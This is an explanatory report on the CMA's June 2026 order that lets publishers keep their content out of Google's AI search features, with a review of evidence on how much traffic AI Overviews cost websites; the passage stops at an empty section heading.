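# How publishers and search specialists reacted to the CMA's June 2026 ruling on Google

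## What the CMA ordered and what publishers had asked for

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to let website owners keep their pages out of its AI search features without leaving ordinary search. The order, formally the Publisher Conduct Requirement, mainly concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of search that gives longer AI-written answers. Publishers had complained that these features use their work to answer readers' questions, and that fewer readers then click through to their sites. During June, newspaper bodies, magazine publishers, campaigners for an open web and specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO, the work of making sites more visible in search results) commented on the order. Much of their disagreement depends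 on its exact wording.

### How a web page ends up in an AI Overview

Google collects web pages with a program called Googlebot, which crawls the web, following links from page to page and copying what it finds. Google stores the copies in an index, and when someone types a query, it looks up the matching pages and ranks them. For an AI Overview, Google also gives the retrieved material to a language model, which writes an answer from it. Google shows the answer with links to some of the sources.

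Using retrieved pages as source material in this way is called grounding. The CMA's January 2026 consultation paper, *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, records Google as saying that it trains the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode to follow closely the snippets and links that a search returns. Google said that if a publisher withdrew from grounding, these features could not produce accurate, up-to-date and cited answers from that publisher's content.

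Google also uses web pages to train Gemini, its family of large AI models, from which it derives the models inside Search. It can then fine-tune the derived models, which means adjusting them with further content. Grounding happens afresh with each query, so a publisher can stop it at any point. Opting out of training only affects later training, because a model keeps what it has already learned from a page.

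Googlebot collects pages for all of these purposes and for ordinary search listings in the same crawl, so a site could not allow the crawler for search but block it for AI.

### The controls that existed before June 2026

A website can use a text file, robots.txt, to tell crawlers which pages or directories to avoid. A publisher could use it to block Googlebot entirely, but would then disappear from search as well. The European Publishers Council, an association of media companies, told the CMA that this was not commercially viable for most publishers. The CMA's own figures support that view. Among 13 news and press publishers that supplied data, Google Search and Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, together accounted for 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. A publisher could also add a noindex tag to a single page, but this removed the page from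 the ordinary results as well as the AI features.

The nosnippet tag came closest to a real opt-out. It keeps the link in the ordinary results but removes the preview text, and Google confirmed to the CMA that it does not use pages with this tag to create AI Overviews. However, people decide what to click partly by reading the preview. The CMA cites Google research in which cutting previews to roughly what a nosnippet page shows reduced traffic to publishers by 45%. But that figure dates from 2019, before Search had generative AI, and Google published it in a blog post calling for changes to the EU's copyright directive, where it had an interest in showing that previews were valuable. The CMA also relied on internal Google data on the same point, which it redacted. Even if the true loss were half as large, few sites that depend on search traffic would have accepted it.

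Google-Extended is the control that publishers most easily misread. It sounds like a crawler, but it is only a label in robots.txt, and Google's documentation says that the crawling is done under its existing crawler names. A site could use the label to keep its content out of the training of future Gemini models, and out of grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers. Google says that the setting does not affect a site's place in Search. It also did not affect whether Google grounded an AI Overview on the site's pages, because AI Overviews are part of Search. Nor did it stop Google from fine-tuning the models used in Search on those pages, even though those models are derived from Gemini. Several publishers told the CMA that they could not work out which other services the setting covered.

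Before June 2026, a publisher could keep its content out of AI Overviews only by giving up its search listings or previews. The one setting that left both intact did not keep content out of AI Overviews.

### From the designation to the order

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA give a firm "strategic market status" in a digital activity where the firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and then set rules for the firm's conduct in that activity. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. Google handles 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to *The UK digital markets regime in action*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys. The designation is not a finding that Google broke the law. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, as parts of Search, but not the Gemini assistant.

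On 28 January 2026 the CMA proposed a first set of rules in four areas, including the use of publishers' content, and took comments until 25 February. In March Google announced that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of generative AI features in Search. In May it announced further changes that made AI, including AI agents, more prominent in Search. Two weeks later the CMA issued the order, its first conduct requirement for Google. On 17 June it imposed a second, described in its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), which requires Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features.

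The June order kept the basic design of the January draft. The most substantial change was the inclusion of fine-tuning, which the CMA had at first left out after hearing two arguments from Google. Google argued that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information but gives it no current information to display, so it creates no substitute for a publisher's site. Google also said it uses the same fine-tuned models to understand queries and rank pages, so it might unintentionally rank a site badly if that site withdrew from fine-tuning.

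Publishers did not accept this, according to the CMA's June decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which has the same title as the consultation paper. DMG Media (owner of the Daily Mail), the Financial Times and Guardian Media Group were among those who thought Google could get round the opt-out by relying on fine-tuning if a site withdrew from grounding. They also thought their content was valuable for fine-tuning, and that they could bargain over it only if they could withhold it. Google then told the CMA that it could, after all, exclude content withheld through Google-Extended when fine-tuning models used only to write AI answers. The CMA judged the extra cost modest and added a duty to do so.

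Google's concession concerned models used only to write answers, whereas the order covers the models "used to generate responses", with no such limit. If Google uses one model both to rank pages and to write answers, that model falls under the order's wording but not under the concession.

### What Google must do

The CMA's binding *Publisher CR Notice* is five pages long. The duties fill about two of those pages, under the headings of controls, transparency and attribution, with a clause against retaliation at the end.

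Google must give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from training and from grounding, both inside Search and in services outside it such as Gemini. This applies to content Google collects with Googlebot or another crawler doing the same work for search. The CMA is concerned with pages that sites hand over because they need to be in search, so the order can cover Gemini even though it is outside the designation. For grounding inside Search, publishers must be able to opt out both whole directories and single pages. Google must extend the controls as its products change, and it may not obtain withheld content by another route.

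The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* set out how the regulator expects the order to work in practice, with two controls for publishers. Google-Extended is to cover all training, now including the fine-tuning of models in Search, as well as grounding outside Search. A separate control is to cover grounding inside Search. Google began testing a switch for this on the day of the order in Search Console, its free service for site owners. A publisher that wants to opt out of everything will need to use both controls. Google need not remove content that its models have already been trained on. It may not knowingly pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may take the same pages from an open-source dataset whose makers obtained them legally.

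The transparency duties require Google to publish an explanation, in terms publishers can understand, of how it uses content for training and grounding and what each control does. It may withhold commercial information if disclosure could significantly harm its business. Google must also give each publisher figures on how users engage with that publisher's content in the AI features, separate from the figures for the rest of Search. The CMA expects these to include impressions (how often Google displayed the content), clicks, and the click-through rate (the share of impressions that led to a click).

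The order's wording on attribution is softer. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach them, but it may weigh this against user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity. The January notes went further in one respect, calling for access to any source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. The CMA dropped that phrase as ambiguous and technically hard to apply. It also dropped its request for metrics on how factual the answers are, so Google need only explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure this.

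The last clause forbids Google to penalise a publisher for opting out, for example by ranking it lower in ordinary results. In its notes, the CMA says that Google should not keep or introduce a ranking signal whose purpose is to push down sites that opt out, and that a site should not lose its snippets for opting out. On paper, this removes the penalty that came with nosnippet. But the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to control every second-order effect of an opt-out on its ranking system, so a drop in ranking afterwards would not by itself give a publisher a case. The test of purpose appears in the June notes but was not part of January's ban on displaying such sites differently. Google also remains free to advertise the benefits of staying in, and to strike deals with publishers over their use of the controls.

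### What publishers asked for and what they got

Publishers and their trade bodies wanted much more than the CMA ordered. The table compares the main requests in the consultation with the final order. Not every publisher made every request, and other businesses, such as the ticket seller Trainline, also made some of them.

| Request | In the June order? |
|---|---|
| Opt-out for single pages | Yes, with a later start |
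| Control over fine-tuning | Yes, for content not already in the models |
| Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode | No |
| Separate choices for training, fine-tuning and grounding | Only in part, through the split between the two controls |
| Different crawlers for search and for AI | No |
| No AI use unless the publisher first agrees | No |
| Terms of payment | No, but the CMA may return to the question |
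| Click data for each AI feature | No, one set of figures for all of them together |
| No use of withheld pages from open-source datasets | No |
| A minimum standard for the prominence of source links | No |
| A complaints process for wrong attribution | No |
| An independent audit at the outset | No |
| A start in less than six months | No |

The requests differ so much in importance that counting rows would be a poor way to judge the result. The January proposal included the page-level control only in the accompanying notes, which Google may depart from if it can show that it complies by other means. The CMA moved the control into the order itself, which doesn't give Google that option. Google had objected that page-level control would require constant re-crawling, but the CMA said it had seen no evidence of this.

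### Whose pages, and whose screens

A "publisher" in the order is any party that makes content available on the web, wherever it is based, including national newspapers, shops, hobbyists' blogs and price-comparison sites. The duties on controls, transparency and attribution apply only to AI answers shown to people in the UK, and Google may rely on the location that a person's device reports. Michael Dobler therefore advised readers of a German trade site to check the UK share of their search traffic (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*).

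A British publisher can keep its reporting out of AI Overviews in the UK, but the order gives it no right to do so abroad. This is a large gap for some papers. According to figures the CMA cites, the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas, and the Independent earns about a quarter of its revenue in the United States. Google may choose to apply the controls more widely, and Google-Extended already works worldwide.

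This limit does not apply to the clause against retaliation, because the CMA thought Google might respond to a UK opt-out by ranking the site lower outside the UK.

### The timetable

The CMA's order sets two dates. Nearly all of it, including the opt-out for directories, the click figures and the attribution duty, came into force after six months, on 3 December 2026. Only the page-level control has nine months, until 3 March 2027, because Google said it needed the time for engineering. The CMA's press release of 3 June was therefore imprecise in saying that Google would have "nine months to implement all changes". It was also imprecise in saying that publishers will "now" have effective tools, because Google was not yet required to supply any.

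Google must report on its compliance by the dates in the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice*. The first report covers the six months to 3 December 2026 and is due by 3 January 2027. The second is due by 3 July 2027, and later reports will be annual so long as the CMA is broadly satisfied. Each report must include data on how many publishers use the controls, and the CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version. The order runs until 10 October 2030, when the designation expires, unless the CMA changes or revokes it sooner. The 2024 Act allows fines of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover for a breach.

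## Google's account of the new control

Google announced the Search Console switch on the day of the order, although it did not have to offer publishers anything until December. The announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, is a short blog post about AI in Search that covers the switch in its second half.

### The post of 3 June

Google opened by saying that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion. It wrote that people were more satisfied with Search and searched more often, and that their new kinds of questions created "new opportunities" for publishers, brands and creators to reach them. None of this measures visits to websites, and people could search more often without clicking on any results.

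Google said it had added more links within the text of its AI answers, along with previews of the linked sites, but gave no figures. It had also extended Preferred Sources to AI Overviews and AI Mode. This feature lets people choose which sites they see more prominently, so it probably helps a national newspaper more than a small specialist site that few readers know by name. Google also pointed site owners to its updated guidance on becoming more visible in AI answers, which includes advice to offer "unique, non-commodity content".

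Google said it was listening to publishers and creators, and described the new toggle as part of a "long history of designing tools" such as snippet controls and Google-Extended. This description makes the older tools sound more useful than they were, because none of them could remove a site from AI Overviews while leaving its ordinary listing and preview in place.

Google did not concede in the post that AI Overviews reduce visits to other sites, and it did not mention the order. It named the CMA once, as a regulator it was "engaging with", so a reader who knew nothing else would take the toggle for a voluntary improvement. Google had a fair reason not to claim compliance, since the order was still six months from taking effect and the toggle lacked the page-level control that the CMA requires, but that doesn't explain why it left out the order altogether.

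News reports linked the new control to lost traffic, and readers could easily mistake that link for Google's own. Reuters' *Google must let UK publishers opt out of AI search* (2026) puts a sentence on the sharp fall in click-through rates at news sites directly before Google's announcement. In *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping*, written for the Associated Press, Chan (2026) recalled the CMA's finding that news publishers had lost traffic since AI Overviews arrived, then quoted from Google's post, attributing it to Mrinalini Loew, Google's general manager of search ecosystem. In March, a summary line in Reuters' *Google developing options to allow AI opt-out in search* (2026) had said that the planned changes were partly meant to "ease publisher concerns". Google itself wrote about giving publishers more control, but did not say that their traffic was a problem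 it needed to solve.

### From "exploring" to testing

The timing of Google's three posts suggests that it was answering the regulator, because each came out on a day when the CMA's process moved forward. On 28 January, when the CMA opened its consultation, Google wrote in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring" an opt-out from its generative AI features. It said new controls had to be simple for site owners and must not break Search in a way that gave people a "fragmented or confusing experience". On 18 March, when the responses to the consultation appeared on the CMA's website, Google (2026) wrote that it was "developing" the opt-out and did not repeat the warning about fragmentation. On 3 June it said it was "beginning to test" the opt-out.

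In February, between the first two posts, a senior Google executive told a London conference held by FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, that the opt-out was a "huge engineering project". According to PPC Land, a trade site about online marketing, the hard part was keeping pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while still indexing and ranking them normally. That is plausible, because ordinary search results and the AI features share one crawl and one index. Still, Google had a version to test about four months after saying it was "exploring" the idea, so either the project was smaller than the executive suggested or Google had already started on it in January.

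Google built the control during the consultation, before the CMA issued its order, while also trying to narrow the rules that would come with it. The CMA noted in its decision of 3 June that Google had already told it to expect parts of the control that month.

### Google's objections in the consultation

Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), dated 25 February, is much blunter than the blog posts. Google conceded the opt-out itself early. After some weeks of talks with publishers, it recognised the control's "potential utility" for them and considered the control achievable. It also described the control as the CMA's proposal, which it did not do in June. Most of its objections were to the duties around the opt-out.

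Google did not explain in January how an opt-out might fragment Search, but in February it linked the concern to page-level control. It argued that people would get an inconsistent experience if publishers kept moving single pages in and out, and that withdrawing a page would not reliably fix a recurring error because the AI features do not give the same answer every time. This concern is narrower than January's, and it is odd that Google raised it while accepting a switch that removes whole sites, since losing a whole site should change the answers more than losing one page. Google later accepted that page-level control was feasible, but warned that both it and publishers would suffer if the industry then settled on a different standard. The CMA agreed to consider changing the clause if that happened.

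Google argued that crediting too many sources would damage people's trust in the links and could reduce clicks. It objected to the phrase "significant contribution" in the January notes, which the CMA later dropped. Google gave the example of someone asking for the population of London. Its system may fetch pages about London in Canada as well as the British capital, then discard the Canadian ones. Those pages contributed in a loose sense, and Google said it would have to show dozens of such sources to be safe. A discarded page hardly seems to make a *significant* contribution, but the CMA had not said what would count as one. The example doesn't show that more links generally mean fewer clicks, and Google published no click data to support the claim. By June it was presenting its additional inline links as a way to encourage people to click through.

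Google also thought a duty to credit sources was unnecessary, but the CMA kept it. Google reasoned that publishers who disliked its attribution would soon be able to withdraw their content, which would give it an incentive to credit them well. The strength of that incentive depends on how many publishers are in a position to withdraw.

Google's complaint about its competitors had more effect. The rules bind only Google, so a company such as OpenAI does not have to explain how it uses publishers' pages. Google said this would place it under heavier restrictions than its "close AI rivals", while the government was still working on transparency rules for AI developers in general. Elsewhere in the document, it argued that AI assistants such as ChatGPT complement search engines and are not rivals to AI Overviews. These claims are compatible because the order also applies to Gemini, which does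 compete with ChatGPT. Even so, Google stressed the competition when it objected to new duties and played it down when the CMA counted more competition among the benefits. The CMA replied that the order deals with problems arising from Google's position in general search. But it dropped the request for factuality metrics, partly because publishing them could put Google at a disadvantage, and it no longer expects Google to list every product that each control covers.

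Google also lost a related argument, which perhaps drew little attention because the result is easy to miss. It had opposed splitting Google-Extended into separate controls for training and grounding, calling the idea "a free-rider's charter" because publishers could stay in grounding for the traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA did not split Google-Extended, but the final order allows this combination within Search. A publisher can leave the toggle on, so that AI Overviews still link to its pages, and use Google-Extended to keep those pages out of future training.

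The consultation response also helps explain why Google conceded nothing about traffic in June. In it, Google said its recent changes to Search had not harmed publishers. It blamed falling traffic on a shift towards social media and podcasts that began long before AI Overviews reached the UK in September 2024 and AI Mode in July 2025. It added that AI Overviews bring publishers "higher quality clicks", and that total clicks from its organic results had not materially changed.

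These points are weaker than they first appear. A decline that began before AI Overviews could still have sped up because of them. Total clicks could also hold steady while newspapers lose visits and other sites gain them, and Google itself said that traffic was going to an increasingly diverse set of publishers. Google countered the CMA's figure of 37% for news referrals with research by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in which search engines, social media and other online intermediaries together account for 29% of the time people spend on news. Both figures can be right, because Ofcom's is a share of readers' time and the CMA's is a share of visits arriving from other sites. Google's objection that few publishers had supplied the CMA's data was stronger.

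### How the toggle works

Google's help page *Search generative AI control* describes how site owners can include their links and content in Google's AI search features or exclude them. An owner opens the site in Search Console, goes to Settings and selects "Search generative AI". Every site is included by default.

The third option copies the setting of a parent property. A property in Search Console can be a whole domain, a subdomain such as blog.example.com, or everything under an address such as https://example.com/business/. Unless the owner overrides it, each property follows the nearest parent that has its own setting. A newspaper could therefore keep its news pages in AI Overviews and take its recipes out, if the recipes have their own folder and the paper has registered that folder as a property.

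Google matches addresses literally, so owners could leave some pages out by mistake. A setting for https://www.example.com/ does not cover https://example.com/, and a setting for the https version of a folder does not cover the http version. An owner who wants to exclude everything should exclude the whole domain, then check that nobody has overridden the setting for any part of it.

A change generally needs a few days to take effect. Google says content will drop out one or two days after the control goes live, though copies held in its systems can delay this. That is quick enough for archived material, but many news stories will have had most of their readers by then.

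When an owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in AI Overviews, in AI Mode and in the AI Overviews shown in Discover, and stops using its pages to write answers there. Owners cannot keep the links while withholding the text. Google says in both the blog post and the help page that the site gets no visits or impressions from these features. Google still answers the same questions using other sites, and it warns owners that the remaining content "may appear similar to yours". If a competitor has rewritten a newspaper's exclusive, the substance of the story can still appear in an AI Overview, with a link to the competitor.

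Several things stay as they were:

- **Ordinary search.** Google says that it does not use the setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. It may still use an excluded site's pages to improve Search as a whole, for instance to understand the language of queries.
- **Training.** The toggle has no effect on it, so an owner who wants to leave entirely needs Google-Extended as well.
- **The Gemini app.** The toggle does not cover it either, as 9to5Google, a technology news site, pointed out on the day of the launch.
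- **Merchant Center and Google Ads.** A shop that supplies product data through Merchant Center has made a separate choice, which the toggle does not override. Presumably its products can still appear in AI answers after it has excluded its website.

The boundary between AI features and ordinary search is less clear for news. Top Stories, the carousel of news articles in search results, now sometimes appears inside an AI Overview. Shehata of NewzDash, which tracks search results, found that this embedded carousel and the separate one did not appear together. Shehata expects that a publisher using the toggle will probably disappear from the embedded version, but Google had not confirmed this when Search Engine Journal reported it in August. If Shehata is right, a newspaper that opts out could lose its place in Top Stories for some searches even though its ranking had not changed.

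### From a British test to a worldwide setting

In June Google offered the toggle to only some site owners in the UK. The setting took effect on 17 June, two weeks after the announcement, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026). By 9 July it had reached some accounts in the United States and elsewhere. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) quotes one user who could see it in "a handful of properties" but not all.

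Google completed the rollout of the control on 31 August. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's note that the control was now available to "all websites worldwide". The new performance reports, which Google had launched alongside the control (Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026), went worldwide the same day, still without click data. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026) adds that some site owners might not see a report yet, either because the reports were still rolling out, according to Google's help pages, or because their sites had too few impressions in AI features.

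Most of the order came into force on 3 December 2026, three months after site owners everywhere got access to the toggle. The order covers only AI answers shown to people in the UK, but Google lists no option for limiting an exclusion to one country. A British newspaper that opts out therefore seems to disappear from AI Overviews for its American readers too. That suits a paper that wants to withdraw everywhere, but a paper that earns much of its money abroad cannot try the opt-out in Britain first.

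## What is known about AI Overviews and lost clicks

To decide how to set the toggle, a publisher needs some idea of how many readers it loses to AI Overviews. Publishers say the summaries take their visitors. Google says it still sends websites billions of clicks a day, and that the visits are now better. The strongest evidence is a randomised experiment from early 2026, which supports the publishers on the number of clicks and found no sign that the remaining visits are better. Its results also suggest that some of the most quoted figures are too high, or that people quote them for things they don't measure.

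### The Pew study

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, which first published them in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Pew recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. On 10 and 11 April, the researchers repeated the searches to see which ones produced an AI Overview, and about 18% did.

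People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI Overview, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with an overview (26%) than one without (16%).

Pew ran its check some time after the searches, so it must have put some of them in the wrong group. Those errors would tend to make the difference look smaller than it was. The researchers also collected at most three cited sources per overview, so the 1% figure leaves out clicks on sources further down the list.

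Google said that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. A more basic problem is that Google decides which searches get an AI Overview and does not publish its criteria, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out. In Pew's data, long searches and questions were more likely to get one. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need a website, with or without an overview. If Google tends to show overviews for searches like that, searches with overviews will lead to fewer clicks even if the overviews change nobody's behaviour.

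Pew used a statistical model to adjust for each search's length and grammar and for differences between people. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared. But the model could adjust only for what the researchers measured, and two questions of the same length may differ a lot in how easily one sentence can answer them. Chapekis and colleagues accept that their data cannot show that overviews caused the difference.

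### A randomised experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by choosing at random who saw the overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them use a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

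The extension also recorded when it hid an overview that Google had produced, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one. On these searches, people made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when they saw the overview and 0.61 when they didn't, a drop of 38%. These figures include clicks on links inside the overview, so the drop is a net loss. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no outside website, compared with 54% without it. On searches where Google had produced no overview, the two groups behaved almost alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. In a June revision, Agarwal and Sen put the drop in clicks at 39.8%.

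Their April figures also provide a check on Pew's method of comparing searches with and without an overview. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and those without one averaged 0.63, a gap of 40%. In this sample, the comparison gives almost the same answer as the experiment. It exaggerates the effect more for the share of searches that led to no click, with a gap of 22 percentage points against 18 in the experiment. Pew's finding that clicks roughly halve is therefore probably only a little high.

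The 38% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were about 42% of those in the experiment. Across all searches, people made an average of 0.52 clicks per search with overviews switched on and 0.64 with them hidden, a drop of about 19%. Most sites also have readers who don't come from Google, so the 38% does not measure how much of its total traffic a website loses.

The loss also varies by type of search. According to PPC Land's account of the June revision, Agarwal and Sen found a large effect on searches for information but no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, although they had far fewer of those searches. A newspaper that readers look up by name is probably less exposed than a site that publishes how-to guides.

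Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. With an overview there, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. Overviews lower down made no difference. Moving overviews down might not restore the clicks, though, because Google chooses their position and may choose it differently for different kinds of search.

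The experiment covered only Americans using Chrome on a desktop computer, so it did not directly measure effects on phone users or British readers. Agarwal and Sen also did not report results for news sites separately. They had planned for about 1,500 participants, according to the trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

Two weeks is also a short time to test Google's claim that AI Overviews lead people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, but their margin of error was wide. People who saw Google as usual made about 98 searches each, and the overviews could have added up to 20 of those. The totals for clicks are clearer. On searches with an overview, people who saw it made about 16 clicks each over the two weeks, compared with about 23.5 for people who didn't.

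The AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, although Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. They treat this result as only suggestive because many people in the group dropped out or bypassed the extension. Those who stayed rated Google Search much lower than the other two groups did, whereas hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to ratings.

The experiment shows what happens when the whole overview disappears, which a single publisher cannot bring about by opting out.

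### Wikipedia's search traffic

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect in Wikipedia's traffic records. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German versions, and did the same for a similar number of articles with French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024.

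The English articles in the German comparison averaged 4,222 search visits a month before the change and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 16%. But search visits to the German versions of the same articles also fell, by 11%, without AI Overviews. The English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this amounts to about 100 million visits a month. The English figures alone would have made the loss from AI Overviews look about three times as large.

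These percentages are far below 38% partly because they cover every visit from a search engine, including visits that AI Overviews could not have affected. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews for only some searches there. If all the lost visits were from American readers, the loss would be about 12 to 14% of their search visits. The main weakness of the method is that anything else that reduced English-language traffic in mid-2024, such as a faster move to chatbots, would look like an effect of AI Overviews.

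Some sites may gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that communities on Reddit, the discussion site, had more comments and more people commenting after exposure to AI Overviews. Google often cites Reddit in them. Older research on Google News, which shows headlines and links from many publishers, found that Spanish publishers lost visits when the service was unavailable in Spain. AI Overviews also include links, so they might reasonably have been expected to bring readers to publishers too, but people went to Google News to find an article, whereas an AI Overview often gives them the answer they wanted.

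### Where the 47.5% and 79% come from

Both figures come from 2025 research by Authoritas, which sells search-analysis software. Brooker (2025) reports in *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* that Authoritas took 3,500 search terms based on stories that mainstream UK publishers ran between 16 and 22 April 2025, and found that 426 of them (12.2%) produced an AI Overview on desktop. For those searches, Authoritas estimated that publishers' click-through rates fell by 47.5% on desktop and 37.7% on mobile.

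Authoritas relied on estimates, based partly on people's tendency to click more on results nearer the top. It said it had no choice because Google would not share detailed data. Google called the study "inaccurate and based on flawed assumptions and analysis", and said the search terms did not represent all those that bring people to news sites. Foxglove, a UK campaign group, had commissioned the research to support a legal complaint to the CMA, so both Foxglove and Google had an interest in the result. Still, 47.5% is close to what Pew found, and the mobile figure is close to the experiment's result for desktop.

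The 79% figure is much weaker. Foxglove's *REVEALED* (2025) claims in its headline that Google is already "pinching 79% of traffic from real journalists". The article first says that news publishers "could" lose more than three quarters of their traffic from people searching for news because of AI Overviews, then again treats the 79% as an actual loss.

A 79% loss can't be typical, given the study's other numbers. If 12.2% of search terms produce an overview and each of those loses 47.5% of its clicks, the loss across all terms is about 6%, assuming each term brings in the same number of readers. Even at 79% per affected term, it would be less than 10%. The 79% figure makes sense only as a worst case for a single search. In the randomised experiment, even the first ordinary result lost about half of its clicks to an overview at the top of the page.

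The rate was 12.2% overall but varied widely by type of search. Authoritas found AI Overviews for 12.5% of searches about specific current stories, 30.3% of searches about stories at least a year old, and half of searches about health or horoscopes. In May 2025 Jaffer Zaidi, a Google vice-president responsible for news partnerships, said that Google deliberately does not show them for hard news. In the spring of 2025, therefore, AI Overviews were a greater threat to publishers' archives and health pages than to their coverage of the day's news.

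### Comparisons over time

Ahrefs, which sells marketing software, published one of the highest commonly cited estimates. It compared click-through rates for 300,000 search terms in December 2023, before AI Overviews existed, with the rates two years later. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) puts the loss for top-ranking pages at 58%, up from 34.5% in an earlier edition. PPC Land reports that the marketing agency Seer Interactive, using data from 42 client organisations, found that click-through rates on searches with AI Overviews fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025.

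Such comparisons can make AI Overviews look responsible for a fall that had other causes, as the Wikipedia figures show. Seer's own data give two reasons for caution. Clicks on adverts fell even more, by 68%, on searches with overviews, whereas Agarwal and Sen found no effect on adverts, though they had few clicks to study. Seer also found that the click-through rate on informational searches *without* an overview rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025. It explained that more of these searches now come from people who were going to click anyway. The gap in click-through rates between searches with and without overviews can therefore widen as Google adds overviews to more searches, even if nobody changes their habits.

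The other number that publishers often quote, a fall of about a third in traffic from Google, comes from Chartbeat, whose audience-measurement software runs on thousands of publishers' websites. Chartbeat records real visits, so it doesn't need to estimate clicks. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford published the figure in *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). Tobitt's *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (2026) adds a longer comparison, and Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) breaks the decline down by publisher size.

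| Period | Publishers | Change in visits from search |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 2,576 sites worldwide | −33% (Google) |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 797 US sites | −38% (Google) |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | Worldwide | −34% (Google) |
| From May 2023 | Worldwide | −21% (Google) |
| Two years to early 2026 | Small, 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day | −60% (search engines) |
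| Two years to early 2026 | Medium, 10,000 to 100,000 page views a day | −47% (search engines) |
| Two years to early 2026 | Large, over 100,000 page views a day | −22% (search engines) |

The 33% fall in one year is larger than the 21% fall since May 2023, which suggests that traffic rose in between. If both figures end in November 2025, traffic must have been about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The US presidential election probably made November 2024 an unusually busy month for news sites, and so a poor starting point for a comparison.

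The Reuters Institute says it is not clear how much of the fall is due to AI Overviews. The experiment allows a rough estimate. Hiding every overview changed total clicks by about 19%, and American users already had AI Overviews in November 2024, so the further spread of overviews over the following year should have reduced clicks by less than that. If the result holds for news sites, AI Overviews explain less than half of the 38% fall in the United States. That is far from certain, because the effect may well differ on phones and small sites seem to have lost far more than large ones.

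Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, so publishers did not lose a third of their readers. Axios considers that decline normal for a year with fewer elections. Readers who came directly, or through email and apps, offset some of the lost clicks. Chatbots contributed little, accounting for less than 1% of referred page views.

### A forecast of 43%

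The Reuters Institute's report also contains a forecast of a 43% fall in search traffic, which people can easily confuse with Chartbeat's 33%. The institute surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers from 51 countries and asked how they expected traffic from search engines to change over the next three years. The 43% is the average of the 268 answers, and about a fifth of those who answered expected to lose more than 75%.

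The institute chose these people for their positions, so they are not a random sample of publishers. They know their own traffic well but have no special knowledge of what Google will do. Their expectations matter mainly because they act on them. Many more planned to reduce than to increase their output of practical advice, general news and articles with a long shelf life, because they expect chatbots to produce the same material.

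Authoritas also made a prediction when it said that Google could show AI Overviews for more than 90% of searches if it chose to.

### "Bounce clicks" and better visits

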